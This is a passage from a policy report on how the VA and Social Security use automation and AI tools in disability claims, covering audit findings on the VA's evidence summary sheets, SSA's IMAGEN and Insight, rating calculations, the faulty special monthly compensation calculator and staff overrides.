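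| Routine VA quality reviews | 3 of the 183 decisions | No errors |
| VA national quality reviewers, 2023 | 35 automated decisions based on one reading | 27 needed correction |

When the auditors asked why the regional staff had found nothing wrong, the automation office's managers could not explain it. The VA later explained in its formal reply that the regional staff had in fact reported faults, but the automation office counted a fault only if the software's logic had failed technically. If the software missed a reading in a system it could not search, it had worked as programmed, and the office counted the sheet as accurate. That definition is useful to programmers, but managers cannot tell from a score based on it whether the sheets are safe to use.

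The contractor found a fault in every sheet, while the auditors found faults in fewer than half of the sheets they examined. The contractor probably applied a stricter standard, and some of the faults it found may have been trivial. Only the auditors checked both the sheet and the decision for the same claims.

The routine reviews covered too few decisions to be useful. If 27 percent of decisions are wrong, three picked at random will all be correct about two times in five. The VA draws its quality samples from all claims, so they rarely include claims from a small project, and they are too small to measure accuracy for a single condition.

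The VA chose the 35 decisions in the last row because they depended on one reading, so 27 out of 35 is not an error rate for the whole project. A correction also does not necessarily mean that the veteran's payment was wrong, since some cases may only have needed the missing examination.

### The VA's reply and the changes it made

The VA argued that the auditors had judged an early trial as if it were a finished product. Its automation office was new and short of staff, and the software had trouble with handwriting and ambiguous language. The VA had already given up on a complete summary and now wanted the sheet to include as much of the evidence as the software could find. It had also asked the auditors to include a technology expert, but they replied that they were assessing whether the sheets were accurate enough to use, not how the software worked.

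The VA OIG recommended that the VA improve the sheets, give all staff consistent instructions, check the accuracy of both sheets and decisions, and compare the speed of automated and ordinary claims. The VA accepted the first two. On the third, it refused to tie its checks of the sheets to the accuracy of decisions, arguing that there was "no direct link" because a person decides every claim. That is hard to reconcile with the case of the missing third reading. In the same reply, the VA said it was confident that the tool would make decisions more accurate, which would require some link.

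As early evidence, the VA cited quality reviews that put rating accuracy at 97 percent for automated high blood pressure claims and 94.89 percent for claims without automation. The reply omits the number of claims behind the 97 percent figure, and the eligibility checks would favour the automated claims anyway. A better test would be to withhold the sheet from a random selection of eligible claims and have reviewers check all the decisions without knowing which had used it.

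The VA did make substantial changes:

- In November 2022 it added context to the terms on the sheet, so that a specialist could distinguish "Veteran reports no hypertension" from a diagnosis. The examples it gave the auditors still did not show whether someone had taken a reading during a period of distress.
- In February 2023 it began loading VA medical records as a single file, which cut down on duplicates.
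- It agreed to reprogram the software to require three readings, with an examination if the file had fewer.
- It created a formal process for testing the sheet for each condition at a few offices before wider use, with staff reporting faults as they found them.

The VA also set its contractors accuracy targets of 95 percent for typed text and 85 percent for handwriting. The lower target for handwriting matters most to older veterans, whose service records may exist only as handwritten notes.

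The VA OIG closed the recommendation on instructions in November 2024 and the one on quality checks in September 2025. It closed the other two, on the sheets and on speed, on 17 December 2025, four years after the project began. Closure means the auditors were satisfied with the VA's progress, but the entries give no error rate for the current sheets.

### What staff, lawyers and the VA reported in 2026

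Devlin told the April hearing that the VA updates the tool every six to eight weeks, so the 2022 samples are a poor guide to how it works now. The updates could have removed many of the old faults and added new ones.

Jason Anderson, a former rating specialist who left the VA in May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss". It let him process more claims, but he often had to find evidence it had missed or correct a mistake. Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, said in the same article that his staff now check by hand that the VA has considered all the evidence they submit. Some of his clients had received letters incorrectly saying they had used the wrong form.

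At a July 2026 hearing, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that the VA's tools often produce incorrect information, slow the work down and make claims examiners feel like an "unpaid software tester", according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. In November, Military Times published *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), a Howard Center for Investigative Journalism investigation in which VA employees said that an automated review tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

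The VA disputes that quality has fallen. Its spokesman told The War Horse that it had made several improvements after the 2023 audit and that its accuracy rate had risen from 90 percent at the end of the Biden administration. Sandra Flint, a senior VA official, said at the April hearing that if the tool lacks information, the specialist deciding the claim can find it. That works when the specialist knows something is missing, but in the 2022 case with the third reading, the specialist apparently did not.

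The VA's accuracy figures don't show whether the summary sheets make decisions more or less accurate. At the April hearing the VA cited a rate of more than 94 percent, and Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out that this was the rate per issue and that the rate for whole claims was 83.31 percent, Government Executive reported. Both figures cover claims in general, not just those with a summary sheet. The rate per issue was about 97 percent in spring 2022, when very few offices used the tool. It fell as the tool spread, then recovered while the tool remained in wide use. The VA hired some 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and their inexperience could account for much of the fall and their training for some of the recovery.

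It is also hard to tell from a bad decision whether software caused it. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (2026) reports that Paul Rushing, an Army veteran who had a stroke at 54, received a denial that discussed medical problems unrelated to his own. He suspected that someone had copied text from another veteran's letter. Law Week Colorado's *AI at the VA* describes a veteran who claimed for a brain injury from combat and received a denial based on toxic exposure, which was not part of the claim. At the April hearing, Representative Maxine Dexter submitted a decision that cited Google and contained a passage she thought AI had written. In all three cases the fault is in the text of the decision. The summary sheet lists evidence, so a copying mistake, a badly chosen template or a separate writing tool seems a likelier cause than the summary software.

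Pressure on staff could turn a moderate fault in the sheets into a serious one. VA employees told NOTUS that they have to spend 80 percent of their working hours on cases and can lose their jobs for missing targets. Debus said this gives some of them a reason to click "approve" on whatever the software has produced. Benjamin Krause, another veterans' lawyer, similarly told Law Week Colorado that staff have no time to go through a 10,000-page file. Both lawyers mostly see claims that went wrong, so their experience can't show how common this is. The pressure would do the most harm when a sheet omits something, because staff can only discover the omission by opening the file.

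In Orto's July 2026 testimony to Congress, *PACT Act Implementation*, the Veterans of Foreign Wars asked the VA to have a qualified employee review everything AI produces, and to arrange independent testing and continuous monitoring. An employee who reviews a sheet can correct it for one veteran, while testing many sheets against complete files would show which kinds of record the software regularly misses. Because a new version comes out every few weeks, the VA would need to repeat the tests after each significant update.

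### Filling in the medical questionnaire

The VA has also been testing software that would change the evidence. Doctors fill in disability benefits questionnaires, usually after examining the veteran, to record findings in the terms that the rating rules use. According to The War Horse, Representative Jack Bergman told the April 2026 hearing that since August 2025 the VA had been piloting an AI program that fills in these questionnaires from the veteran's medical records, which would reduce the need for examinations. The VA's public inventory lists a similar program as not yet deployed, so it is unclear how far the pilot has gone. Another program, which would also have proposed the rating, is on indefinite hold.

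The pilot could reduce delays, since arranging examinations is one of their main causes. It could also save veterans who are frail or live far from a clinic from having to travel. If the file already contains recent and thorough records, an examination may add little.

Doctors write medical records to treat patients. A doctor treating a bad knee may describe the pain and prescribe exercises without measuring how far the knee bends, a measurement the rating rules may require. Software that fills in the questionnaire could leave that answer blank, and the VA could then order an examination. The software could instead treat the missing measurement as evidence of normal movement, which would lower the rating.

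An examination can make up for gaps in the records because it produces new evidence. A questionnaire based on the same records would repeat the gaps, and the rating specialist might read it as a doctor's findings. If a summary sheet omits a reading, the original records are still the evidence. It would therefore matter a good deal whether a clinician checks and signs the completed form and whether each answer links to its source page, but Bergman's description covers neither point.

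The VA could test the software on past claims without affecting anyone's benefits. For veterans who have already had an examination, the software could fill in a second questionnaire using only records from before the examination. Rating specialists could then rate each veteran from one form or the other without knowing which kind they had, and the VA could see how often the ratings differ and in which direction.

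## Searching records and checking draft decisions at Social Security

The medical records for one Social Security claimant can exceed 1,000 pages, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). About 80 percent of the material is unstructured, such as doctors' free-text notes, so a program can't simply look up a value in a labelled field. The Academy cites a study that estimated half the evidence repeated reports of earlier visits, and a large medical facility that said its records grew 60 percent between 2009 and 2018.

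State agencies don't have time to read files like these line by line. They have roughly 12 hours of staff time per new claim, which must also cover management, first appeals and rechecks, and reading 1,000 pages at a minute a page would take nearly 17 hours. Copied text can also mislead examiners. If a doctor writes once that a patient needs a cane and the clinic's software copies the sentence into the next 30 notes, an examiner may count 30 separate observations, or miss the one note showing that the patient no longer uses the cane.

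SSA's two main tools for this work are IMAGEN, which helps state examiners find evidence before they decide a claim, and Insight, which checks the draft text of a judge's decision.

### How IMAGEN searches a file

Medical records reach SSA through an automated data exchange, uploads to a web portal, or paper sent by post or fax, according to SSA's slides in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record in the Context of Social Security* (2026). The blog Social Security News, in *IMAGEN How Skeptical I Am* (2021), reproduced an account of what the software then does:

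1. IMAGEN converts the records into text that a computer can search.
2. It looks for clinical findings, using a medical vocabulary designed for disability claims. The vocabulary covers synonyms, acronyms and abbreviations, so a search for "heart attack" should also find "MI".
3. It suggests entries in SSA's list of disabling impairments that the examiner should consider. A match wins the claim.
4. The examiner can search the file for a particular item, such as a pathology report or a test result severe enough to match the list.

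The tool also organises and displays medical visits, reports and laboratory results, according to *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)*, a description from ACT-IAC, which brings together government and industry technology staff.

Each step can introduce a different error. Conversion can turn an 18 on a poor fax into a 78, which would hide a serious result. A term search can count "no sign of cancer" as a finding of cancer unless the software recognizes the negative. At the third step, an entry on the list might require two poor kidney tests at least 90 days apart. If a June note repeats a January result and the software uses the date of the note, it could count one test as two.

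SSA's rules require signs or laboratory findings from a qualified source, such as a licensed physician or psychologist, to establish an impairment. A diagnosis, a medical opinion or the claimant's account of symptoms is not enough on its own. A useful search result therefore has to lead the examiner to the test or examination behind the diagnosis.

If IMAGEN and the examiner both overlook a possible match, the claim can still succeed on the last two questions. The evidence for those questions is often a remark about how long someone can sit or whether they finish tasks, and software that is good at finding laboratory values may be much less useful for finding such remarks. The software also can't do much for claimants who have few records because they lack insurance or live far from a clinic.

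### What SSA has measured about IMAGEN

IMAGEN had reached 17 states by late 2021. The National Academy of Social Insurance reported that, as of April 2025, some state examiners used it for new claims, reconsiderations and rechecks of people already on benefits.

GAO's *IT Investment Management* (2025) examined IMAGEN as one of three case studies. SSA had set eight performance measures for the tool. Several counted users or tracked which features they used, and another compared processing times with and without IMAGEN. SSA recorded monthly results for six of the measures in 2022, four in 2023 and two in 2024, and it continued the processing-time comparison for only about a year. It did not estimate the return on its investment.

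SSA officials told GAO that teams find it hard to choose useful measures early in a project. In December 2024 they said they were encouraging teams to use the agency's process for tracking results but not requiring it, to avoid overburdening them. SSA agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations, including one to fully carry out its own evaluation process.

SSA does not appear to have published the results of the speed comparison, and they would be hard to interpret if examiners chose when to use the tool. IMAGEN would look slower than it is if examiners saved it for their longest files, and faster than it is if the most capable examiners adopted it first.

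There is also no published error rate for IMAGEN, such as the share of relevant test results it misses. SSA could measure this by checking the software's results against a random sample of full files, much as the VA's auditors did with summary sheets.

The Social Security Administration's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026) reports that examiners are clearing 13 percent more cases a week. That figure covers the whole process, so it doesn't isolate IMAGEN's contribution.

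### The Johns Hopkins contract

SSA also paid for outside research on its disability process. In July 2020 it awarded a $13 million contract to the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, a non-profit research centre, without inviting other bidders. The laboratory had already done about $2 million of work for SSA through an agreement with the Navy. SSA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined what the agency got for its money in *Contract with Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory* (2025).

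The laboratory delivered all ten products in the contract, which ran until October 2023. More than a year after receiving them, SSA had put two into use.

| Product | What the laboratory produced | In use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process Measures | Analysis of where cases sit idle | Yes |
| Dynamic Value Model | Method for developing and testing new products | Yes |
| Case Complexity | Models that score how complex a case is | No |
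| Claimant Timeline Visualization | Prototype timeline of a person's medical and job history | No |
| Predictive Analytics | Models that predict processing time | No |
| Pre-hearing Review | Research on identifying key evidence before a hearing | No |
| Language Technologies Exploration | Models that analyse recorded hearings | No |
| Practice indexes for judges and for legal assistants (two products) | Displays of data about their own work | No |
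| Centralized Scheduling Unit Support | Options for scheduling hearings more efficiently | No |

The two products in use do not search medical files or check decisions. SSA said it had shifted its effort to case preparation and evidence gathering after the process analysis showed that most delays occurred in those early stages. It said most of the products were meant for the future and depended on funding. That is reasonable for research prototypes, some of which ought to fail, but SSA had no formal plan for deciding which of the other eight to pursue.

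The SSA OIG recommended that SSA set measures of whether the two products in use were making the disability programmes more efficient and accurate, and that it plan how to introduce the rest. SSA agreed to make the plan but rejected the measures, arguing that developing them retrospectively would waste resources because the hearings backlog was gone. The auditors replied that without measures SSA could not know whether the products had helped to remove the backlog.

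It is unclear whether SSA has since acted on either recommendation. Social Security Administration OIG's *Office of the Inspector General Audit Recommendations that Had Not Been Implemented* (2026) lists neither, although it is current as of 29 January 2026 and includes recommendations that SSA had rejected. Their absence suggests that the auditors considered both settled. But the Social Security Administration OIG entry for the audit on Oversight.gov, the shared website of federal inspectors general, still showed both as open in a copy from June 2026. One of the two sources may be out of date. Neither source gives any measure or result.

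The January list does include a broader, still-open recommendation from 2023 that SSA uniformly measure the savings and effectiveness of its automation. SSA agreed to take further action.

### How Insight checks a decision

A staff member who decided cases at the office that supports SSA's Appeals Council came up with the idea for Insight. Glaze and colleagues trace how it grew into software for thousands of users. The office had found that nearly all errors in decisions were inadvertent. Staff took shortcuts that usually led to an acceptable result but occasionally caused the kind of mistake a reminder can prevent.

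When a user clicks to analyse a decision, Insight extracts the findings and reasons from the text, then retrieves facts about the claimant from SSA's case systems. It uses fixed rules and machine learning to look for about 30 kinds of problem. If the decision cites a regulation for people over a certain age, for example, Insight can check the claimant's date of birth. It flags each possible problem with a link to the relevant policy, and the user decides whether anything is wrong.

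The check is feasible because SSA decisions have a regular structure. The five questions determine which findings must appear and in what order, and staff write from templates that follow the same sequence. Missing or conflicting findings are therefore much easier to spot than they would be in a doctor's notes.

Hearing offices run Insight on draft decisions so that staff can correct problems before the judge issues the decision. Appeals staff run it on issued decisions to help them recommend whether the Appeals Council should let a decision stand, change it, or send it back for more work (a remand).

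### Evidence on Insight

Most of the published figures on Insight come from the Social Security Administration OIG's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). The appeals office studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all its analysts could use the software. Analysts used it 55 to 60 percent of the time.

| | With Insight | Without Insight |
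| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases returned to the analyst for more work | 12.6 percent | 21.5 percent |

Cases handled with Insight also took 4.7 fewer days on average, after the office filtered out certain sources of delay. A separate study of two kinds of flag found that more than 86 percent were correct. That percentage does not measure how many errors Insight failed to flag.

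These results are encouraging, but analysts chose whether to use the tool, and careful ones may have been more inclined to use it. The difference in returned cases is the strongest evidence because someone other than the analyst judged the work. But the senior staff who returned cases used Insight about a quarter of the time, and may have been more willing to accept work that already dealt with the flags they could see. Comparing the office before and after Insight wouldn't solve the problem because, according to Glaze and colleagues, output per staff member rose from 94 cases in fiscal 2009 to 161 in fiscal 2017, almost entirely before the tool's release.

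There is much less evidence for hearing offices. SSA expected Insight to reduce remands, but the SSA OIG could not tell whether it had. SSA had recorded how often staff used the tool and what it flagged, but had not compared the quality of decisions. In February 2019, SSA told the auditors that Insight could not guarantee fewer remands because many factors affect them.

Hearing offices' obligation to use Insight covered only fully favourable decisions, which is another reason to doubt that it would reduce remands. Claimants who win outright seldom have reason to appeal, so most remands presumably come from decisions that went against the claimant. SSA planned to extend the requirement to unfavourable decisions, where it would have had a better chance of reducing remands.

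The auditors also surveyed staff with access to the tool, and 302 of 633 replied. Of the 274 who had used it, about 80 percent thought its flags were accurate and 74 percent found them useful. Opinions on speed depended on where people worked:

| Effect on the user's own speed | Appeals staff (204) | Hearing staff (70) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster | 75 | 7 |
| No change | 66 | 32 |
| Slower | 15 | 16 |
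| Other answer | 48 | 15 |

One user plausibly suggested that Insight gives most of its feedback once a draft is complete, so acting on a flag means rewriting part of the decision. But a flag saves work for appeals staff, who are looking for faults in someone else's decision.

The SSA office responsible for disability policy had not reviewed the flags, so staff could have been changing decisions to satisfy a rule that Insight applied wrongly. SSA agreed to have that office review the flags and to develop measures of whether Insight was achieving its goals. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and remands as limited. SSA does not appear to have published remand figures for Insight since then.

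### Searching before a decision and checking after it

An examiner who relies on IMAGEN forms a view of the claim partly from what the software found, and a record it missed is as hard to notice as one missing from a VA summary sheet. Insight is used after someone has reviewed the evidence and reached a conclusion. If it misses a problem, the decision stays as it was, while a false flag takes a few minutes to deal with, provided the user is willing to dismiss it.

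Software that searches a file can save more time than software that checks a draft decision, because reading the file takes longer than checking the draft. It can also change the outcome by finding a forgotten test result. Insight checks the decision against data in SSA's case systems and can't detect whether the judge overlooked a hospital record, so a decision could pass every check and still be wrong about how ill the person is.

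Even when SSA uses both kinds of tool, a decision can be consistent with incomplete evidence if IMAGEN misses a record and staff at later stages don't find it either. Staff could also learn to avoid Insight's flags by adding a standard sentence wherever the software checks for an explanation, which would reduce the number of flags without improving the reasoning. SSA would therefore learn more from having reviewers compare a sample of decisions with the full files than from counting flags.

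### Electronic records and generative drafting

SSA has collected some medical records electronically for years, and in 2026 it expanded this exchange to get them faster. The non-profit eHealth Exchange says SSA has chosen it as the network for requesting records under TEFCA, a federal framework for sharing health data (Hoodline, *Social Security Plugs Into Health Data Superhighway To Speed Disability Payouts*, 2026). An SSA official said the exchange provides "complete, structured medical records within seconds or minutes" (Robles, *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*, 2026).

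Structured records could make IMAGEN more reliable as well as faster, because a laboratory value in a labelled field needs no scanning. The doctor's narrative may still be free text inside the electronic record. The gains will also be uneven. A claimant treated at a large connected hospital could have a complete file on the first day, while one whose clinic still uses a fax machine would wait as before. Files may also grow longer if records are easier to request.

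In October 2024 SSA began a project with $1.98 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that invests in agencies' technology and expects repayment. The fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes improvements to IMAGEN and to the case system that state examiners use. The software would flag possible problems in the reasons for a decision and supply information about jobs, giving examiners a tool similar to Insight at the first stage of a claim. The page lists faster, more accurate decisions and potential savings of thousands of work hours a year as expected benefits, but reports no results.

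Generative software could also write the reasons for a decision. SSA told the National Academy of Social Insurance that it was considering this as a future use, and the agency is already extending IMAGEN to write case summaries. Automated drafting would weaken some of Insight's checks, because a missing finding in a person's draft can be a sign that the writer skipped a step in the analysis. A program that always fills in every required finding would remove that sign, even when the evidence for the finding is poor.

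The Social Security Administration (SSA) is still working out its broader approach to AI. In August 2026 its *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) invited ideas on AI, including agents that carry out tasks, with replies due by 28 September. It named five areas of particular interest: choosing projects, recruiting staff, technical infrastructure, training and governance. Measuring results was not on the list, though respondents could raise it. SSA's own auditors and GAO had both asked for better measures. The agency's public page, *Super intelligence at Social Security*, now uses "super intelligence" as the name for the technology and links to SSA's strategy and a list of current and planned uses.

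### Medical notes that software helped to write

SSA sponsored a National Academies workshop on 6 and 7 April 2026 about software that doctors and hospitals use before a record reaches the agency. The National Academies' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) covered tools that draft clinical notes, analyse images, assess symptoms and predict diagnoses. SSA wanted to know how it might identify information that such tools had created or changed, and how much weight to give it. The speakers gave their own views, and the workshop was not meant to reach a consensus.

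SSA relies on findings from qualified clinicians. If software drafts a note from a recorded appointment and the doctor signs it without checking, the file will attribute to the doctor an examination finding that may be incomplete or wrong. An examiner may not be able to tell this from the wording, and could be misled even if IMAGEN retrieves the finding correctly. A drafting tool that reuses earlier notes could also add to the repetition in the file.

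One possible remedy is to exchange records electronically, with labels showing which passages software had drafted and whether a clinician had edited them. SSA would need hospitals and their software suppliers to add these labels. Examiners would also need a rule for using them, because treating every software-drafted note as suspect would penalise patients for their clinic's choice of software.

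## Calculating ratings and payments

After a rating specialist has chosen a percentage for each condition, most of the remaining work is arithmetic that a rules engine can do. The VA combines the separate ratings into one, adds extra money for some severe disabilities and looks up the monthly amount. The rules are fixed and public, so anyone can check the software's result by doing the calculation themselves.

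### Combining several ratings

GAO's chief scientist, Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*, describes a rating as the average loss of earning capacity that goes with a disability. A veteran with ratings of 60, 30 and 20 percent can't have lost 110 percent of it, so the VA does not add the ratings up. It applies each one to the capacity that the earlier ones have left. The 60 percent rating leaves 0.4, the 30 percent rating leaves 0.7 of that, and the 20 percent rating leaves 0.8 of the rest:

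0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224

That means 22.4 percent of the veteran's capacity is unimpaired and 77.6 percent is lost. The VA rounds this to 78, then to the nearest ten, and pays the veteran at the 80 percent rate.

The regulation, which the legal reference site FindLaw reproduces, provides a table for combining ratings. Staff look up the two highest ratings (60 and 30 give 72), then look up that result with the next rating (72 and 20 give 78). They round to the nearest multiple of ten only once, at the end, and round up if the result ends in 5.

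The table rounds to a whole number at every lookup, which sometimes changes the result. For ratings of 60, 30 and 10, the exact figure is 74.8, which would round to 70. The table gives 75, which rounds up to 80. The regulation requires the table, so 80 is correct, and a program that rounded only at the end would underpay the veteran.

The order in which ratings are combined also affects the result. Suppose the veteran with ratings of 60, 30 and 20 percent later gets another 30 percent rating. A program that combined the new 30 with the stored 78 would get 85, which rounds to 90. The regulation requires staff to start again from the most severe condition, which gives 72, then 80, then 84, so the veteran's rating still rounds to 80.

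Because of the rounding, a mistake in one condition's rating may not affect the payment. If the 20 in the first example should have been 10, the combined rating is still 80, but if the 30 should have been 20, the correct combined rating is 70. A different combined rating can change the payment a lot. John Cordle, a Navy veteran whom The War Horse interviewed, went from 40 to 80 percent after an appeal and gained $1,400 a month.

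Software seems to handle this calculation well. The same instructions appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (1998), so programmers have had decades to get them right. When the VA found errors in the printed table, including the row for 89, it reported that no past payments were affected because its systems had calculated the ratings correctly (Department of Veterans Affairs, *Technical Correction to Combined Ratings Table*, 2018).

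### Special monthly compensation

The VA pays special monthly compensation (SMC) for certain severe disabilities and combinations of disabilities. The levels are named after the lettered paragraphs of the law. A veteran who has lost a foot, for example, can receive level K on top of ordinary compensation.

Levels L and above are for veterans who are bedridden or need another person's help with everyday tasks, who have lost two limbs or the use of them, or who are blind in both eyes. The level for a lost arm depends on whether the loss is at the hand, elbow or shoulder, and the level for blindness depends on how much sight remains. Half-steps separate L, M, N and O, and further disabilities can raise the level. At the rates that took effect in December 2023, a veteran with no dependents received $4,651.06 a month at level L and $10,697.23 at the highest level, O + R2.

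Claims processors must enter a second code for the amount due during a long hospital stay at VA expense, when the money for daily help generally stops. They must grant special monthly compensation to anyone whose disabilities qualify, even if the veteran never asked for it. Staff find these rules hard to learn, so the VA requires them to use a calculator and save its results in the veteran's file.

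Until October 2024 the VA had two calculators. The older one, from 2011, is a separate tool on the VA's internal website, and staff copy its results into the rating system by hand. The newer one, whose first documented release was in 2017, was part of the rating system and filled in the codes automatically. Both should have given the same answers.

### Errors in the newer calculator

In November 2023 the VA Office of Inspector General received an allegation that the newer calculator gave wrong results for several combinations of disabilities. Its report, *VBA's Special Monthly Compensation Calculator* (2025), confirmed this. Auditors entered those combinations and others they chose into both calculators and compared the results with the law. The older calculator was right every time, but the newer one made errors at levels from L to O + R2. The VA agreed with all of these findings.

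In one scenario, a veteran has 5/200 vision in the left eye (seeing at five feet what most people see at 200) and can perceive only light with the right. The veteran qualifies for the half-step above L, but the calculator showed no SMC due, a shortfall of $1,153.65 a month. For a veteran who had lost the use of both feet and one hand, the calculator returned only a message that the request had failed.

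Most of the wrong codes would have led to underpayments of $132.74 to $4,170.59 a month (about $50,000 a year). One would have led to a veteran being overpaid by $373.18 a month.

These are all test scenarios, and the auditors did not identify any veteran who had been paid the wrong amount. They chose the combinations by judgement, so their results do not give an error rate for the calculator. A processor might have noticed a wrong result or used the older tool, and a second reviewer must sign decisions above level L. The second signature probably would not have helped the veteran with the eye condition, because it is not required when a decision grants no SMC.

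Neither the VA's benefits staff nor its technology staff could explain the errors or say when they began. The VA had converted the calculator's rules to a new version in 2023 and had not kept the old version for comparison. Mistakes in a rules engine are normally traceable, but without the old rules these were much harder to trace.

It could also have caught the errors earlier by running the same cases through both calculators after the conversion. The auditors said they could not feasibly check every combination and every past version of the law, but a few hundred cases chosen to cover each level would probably have exposed faults this widespread. This comparison would miss any mistake that both calculators share.

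The VA told staff in October 2024 to use only the older calculator and disabled the newer one, which was still off in February 2025. The VA set 31 July 2025 as the target for certifying the repairs and producing a plan for further testing. It does not appear to have announced since then whether the newer calculator is back in use.

The auditors made two recommendations to the VA, but did not recommend that it look for veterans already affected by the errors. The VA should be able to search for them using the saved copies of the results, although someone would have to open the files one at a time.

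### Staff who wrongly overrode the software

Staff can also make mistakes by rejecting a correct result. The VA's rating system shows warnings and suggests results, which claims processors can override if they give a reason. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined five types of override and estimated that staff made about 50,800 of them from April to September 2024. It counted overrides as faulty if they were unwarranted or the reason given was inadequate.

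| What staff overrode | Estimated overrides | Sampled | Faulty in sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning that two ratings may cover the same symptoms | 25,900 | 61 | 22 |
| Percentage calculated from details the processor enters | 12,600 | 24 | 0 |
| Prompt to consider an extra payment for housebound veterans | 11,400 | 10 | 0 |
| Warning about limits on repeat medical examinations | 660 | 137 | 94 |
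| Suggested date when entitlement begins | 160 | 12 | 0 |

From the sample, the auditors estimated that about 9,900 overrides were faulty, with a range of 7,200 to 12,500. In about 5,200 of these, the override itself was wrong. In the other 4,700, the processor was right to override the software but did not properly explain why.

The first row concerns pyramiding, which means rating the same symptom more than once and is prohibited by the regulations. One processor rated a veteran 30 percent for flat feet and 10 percent for plantar fasciitis, a painful heel condition, based on the same foot pain. Without any other ratings, these combine to 37 percent, which rounds to 40, while the flat feet alone would give 30. The veteran received about $3,700 too much.

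In another case, a veteran was due a 100 percent rating for six months and 10 percent after that. The claims processor overrode a warning, scheduled an unnecessary examination and left the 100 percent rating in place. These errors cost the VA about $16,000 in benefits and $490 for the examination.

Of the 96 unwarranted overrides in the sample, 12 had already cost a total of about $67,200, of which $60,800 was for benefits and the rest for examinations. That figure covers only those 12 cases, so the full cost of all 50,800 overrides was probably much higher. Another 76 could affect later payments or lead to unnecessary examinations. These examinations can also be hard on veterans, and in a 2021 policy letter VA acknowledged that some had reported anxiety when told to attend one.

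The zeros in the table are weak evidence that errors are rare. Finding no faults in ten housebound cases is compatible with a fault rate of up to about a quarter. The VA's fiscal 2025 review found that only about 64 percent of overrides of the calculated percentages were accurate. If that were the true rate, a random sample of 24 would almost always contain at least one error, so the two reviews must have applied different standards or looked at different cases.

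The last row shows why staff need to be able to override the software. In 2025, the VA's auditors found that the tool that suggests start dates produced inaccurate ones, and in all 12 sampled cases the processor was right to change the date.

### When to allow, explain and log an override

If the VA had blocked every override of the repeat-examination and pyramiding warnings, it would have prevented about 5,200 wrong overrides and about 21,400 correct ones. A single policy for both warnings makes little sense because their error rates and volumes are so different. Nearly three-quarters of the repeat-examination overrides were unwarranted, and there were only about 25 a week nationwide, so the VA could have a second person approve each one. There were about 1,000 pyramiding overrides a week, and more than four in five were correct, so requiring a second approval for all of them would use a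 lot of staff time to catch relatively few errors.

A better form might help prevent pyramiding. Staff currently type their reason into a blank box. If the form had asked which symptoms supported each rating, the processor in the foot case would have had to write "pain" twice, and the processor or the software might have caught the repetition.

The VA had never published a definition of an adequate reason. When the auditors asked for one, officials replied that a justification should explain how the action "has a correct, acceptable, or reasonable basis". All 31 employees who discussed the matter with the auditors said guidance would help.

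The system logs overrides, but staff rarely reviewed them. The VA assigned the reviews to its quality teams in January 2018 but dropped the procedures in February 2019, partly because the overrides it had reviewed were mostly correct. Unreviewed overrides dated back to 2017, and one office had more than 15,000. One regional office manager told the auditors that there was no good way to filter the list and that staff had to go through it page by page. The management report covered only 90 days at a time, and about one in ten of the overrides it recorded did not appear in the final decision.

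A usable log could show that one processor overrides a warning far more often than colleagues do, and that person may need training or, in rare cases, investigation. It could also show that many processors override the same result, which probably means the software is wrong. But even a good log might have missed the faults in the SMC calculator, because a processor who distrusted the result could use the older tool instead.

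The VA agreed to all five recommendations from its Office of Inspector General. It aims to provide guidance on justifications by 31 July 2026 and bring back override reviews with individual feedback by 31 December 2026. It is also replacing the management report.

### Software that would propose a rating

Staff who use the VA's current tool for calculating a percentage read the evidence and enter the details themselves. A planned program called Smart Ratings Recommendation would have proposed a rating for a claims processor to review and approve. The VA listed it in the inventory of AI programs it released in December 2025. In May 2026 the VA's press secretary told The War Horse that the project "has been paused indefinitely" and had no release date. There have been no reports of a restart since.

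The VA still expects AI to become capable of "preliminary adjudication", according to an account of its AI strategy in Nextgov's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026). The article also found that most of the 28 benefits-processing entries in the inventory were not yet in use. In July 2026, VA officials said that AI would not replace human claims processors, according to Robles's *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (2026). A program that proposes ratings would be consistent with that promise, since a person would still approve each one. It would automate less of the decision than the VA's automatic grants to some survivors do.

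Proposing ratings automatically might not save much time. Paul Shute, who used to direct benefits automation at the VA, told The War Horse that making the decision is one of the quickest parts of a claim. Errors could also be harder to find than in the SMC calculator. The auditors could test the calculator by entering a set of disabilities and looking up the right answer, but no table gives the right rating for a thousand pages of medical notes. Thomas warned that if the VA uses generative AI for claims, staff may struggle to detect its errors, and that it can be unclear who is accountable for a decision, which would complicate appeals.

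If the VA revives the project, the rules for overrides will matter more than they do now. Currently, a processor who changes a calculated percentage must choose a reason from a list and write an explanation, while one who accepts it writes nothing. If the same rule covered proposed ratings, approval would be the quickest option for staff with targets to meet, even when the proposal was wrong. The VA could instead ask for a short reason whether staff accept or change a rating, such as the page of the file that best supports their decision.

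## Granting claims with no human decision-maker

VA software grants some survivors' claims for Dependency and Indemnity Compensation (DIC), sets the payment and sends the decision notice without any employee looking at the file. DIC is a monthly tax-free payment to the spouse, children or parents of a veteran whose death the VA links to military service. Programs that propose a rating, by contrast, leave the final decision to a claims processor.

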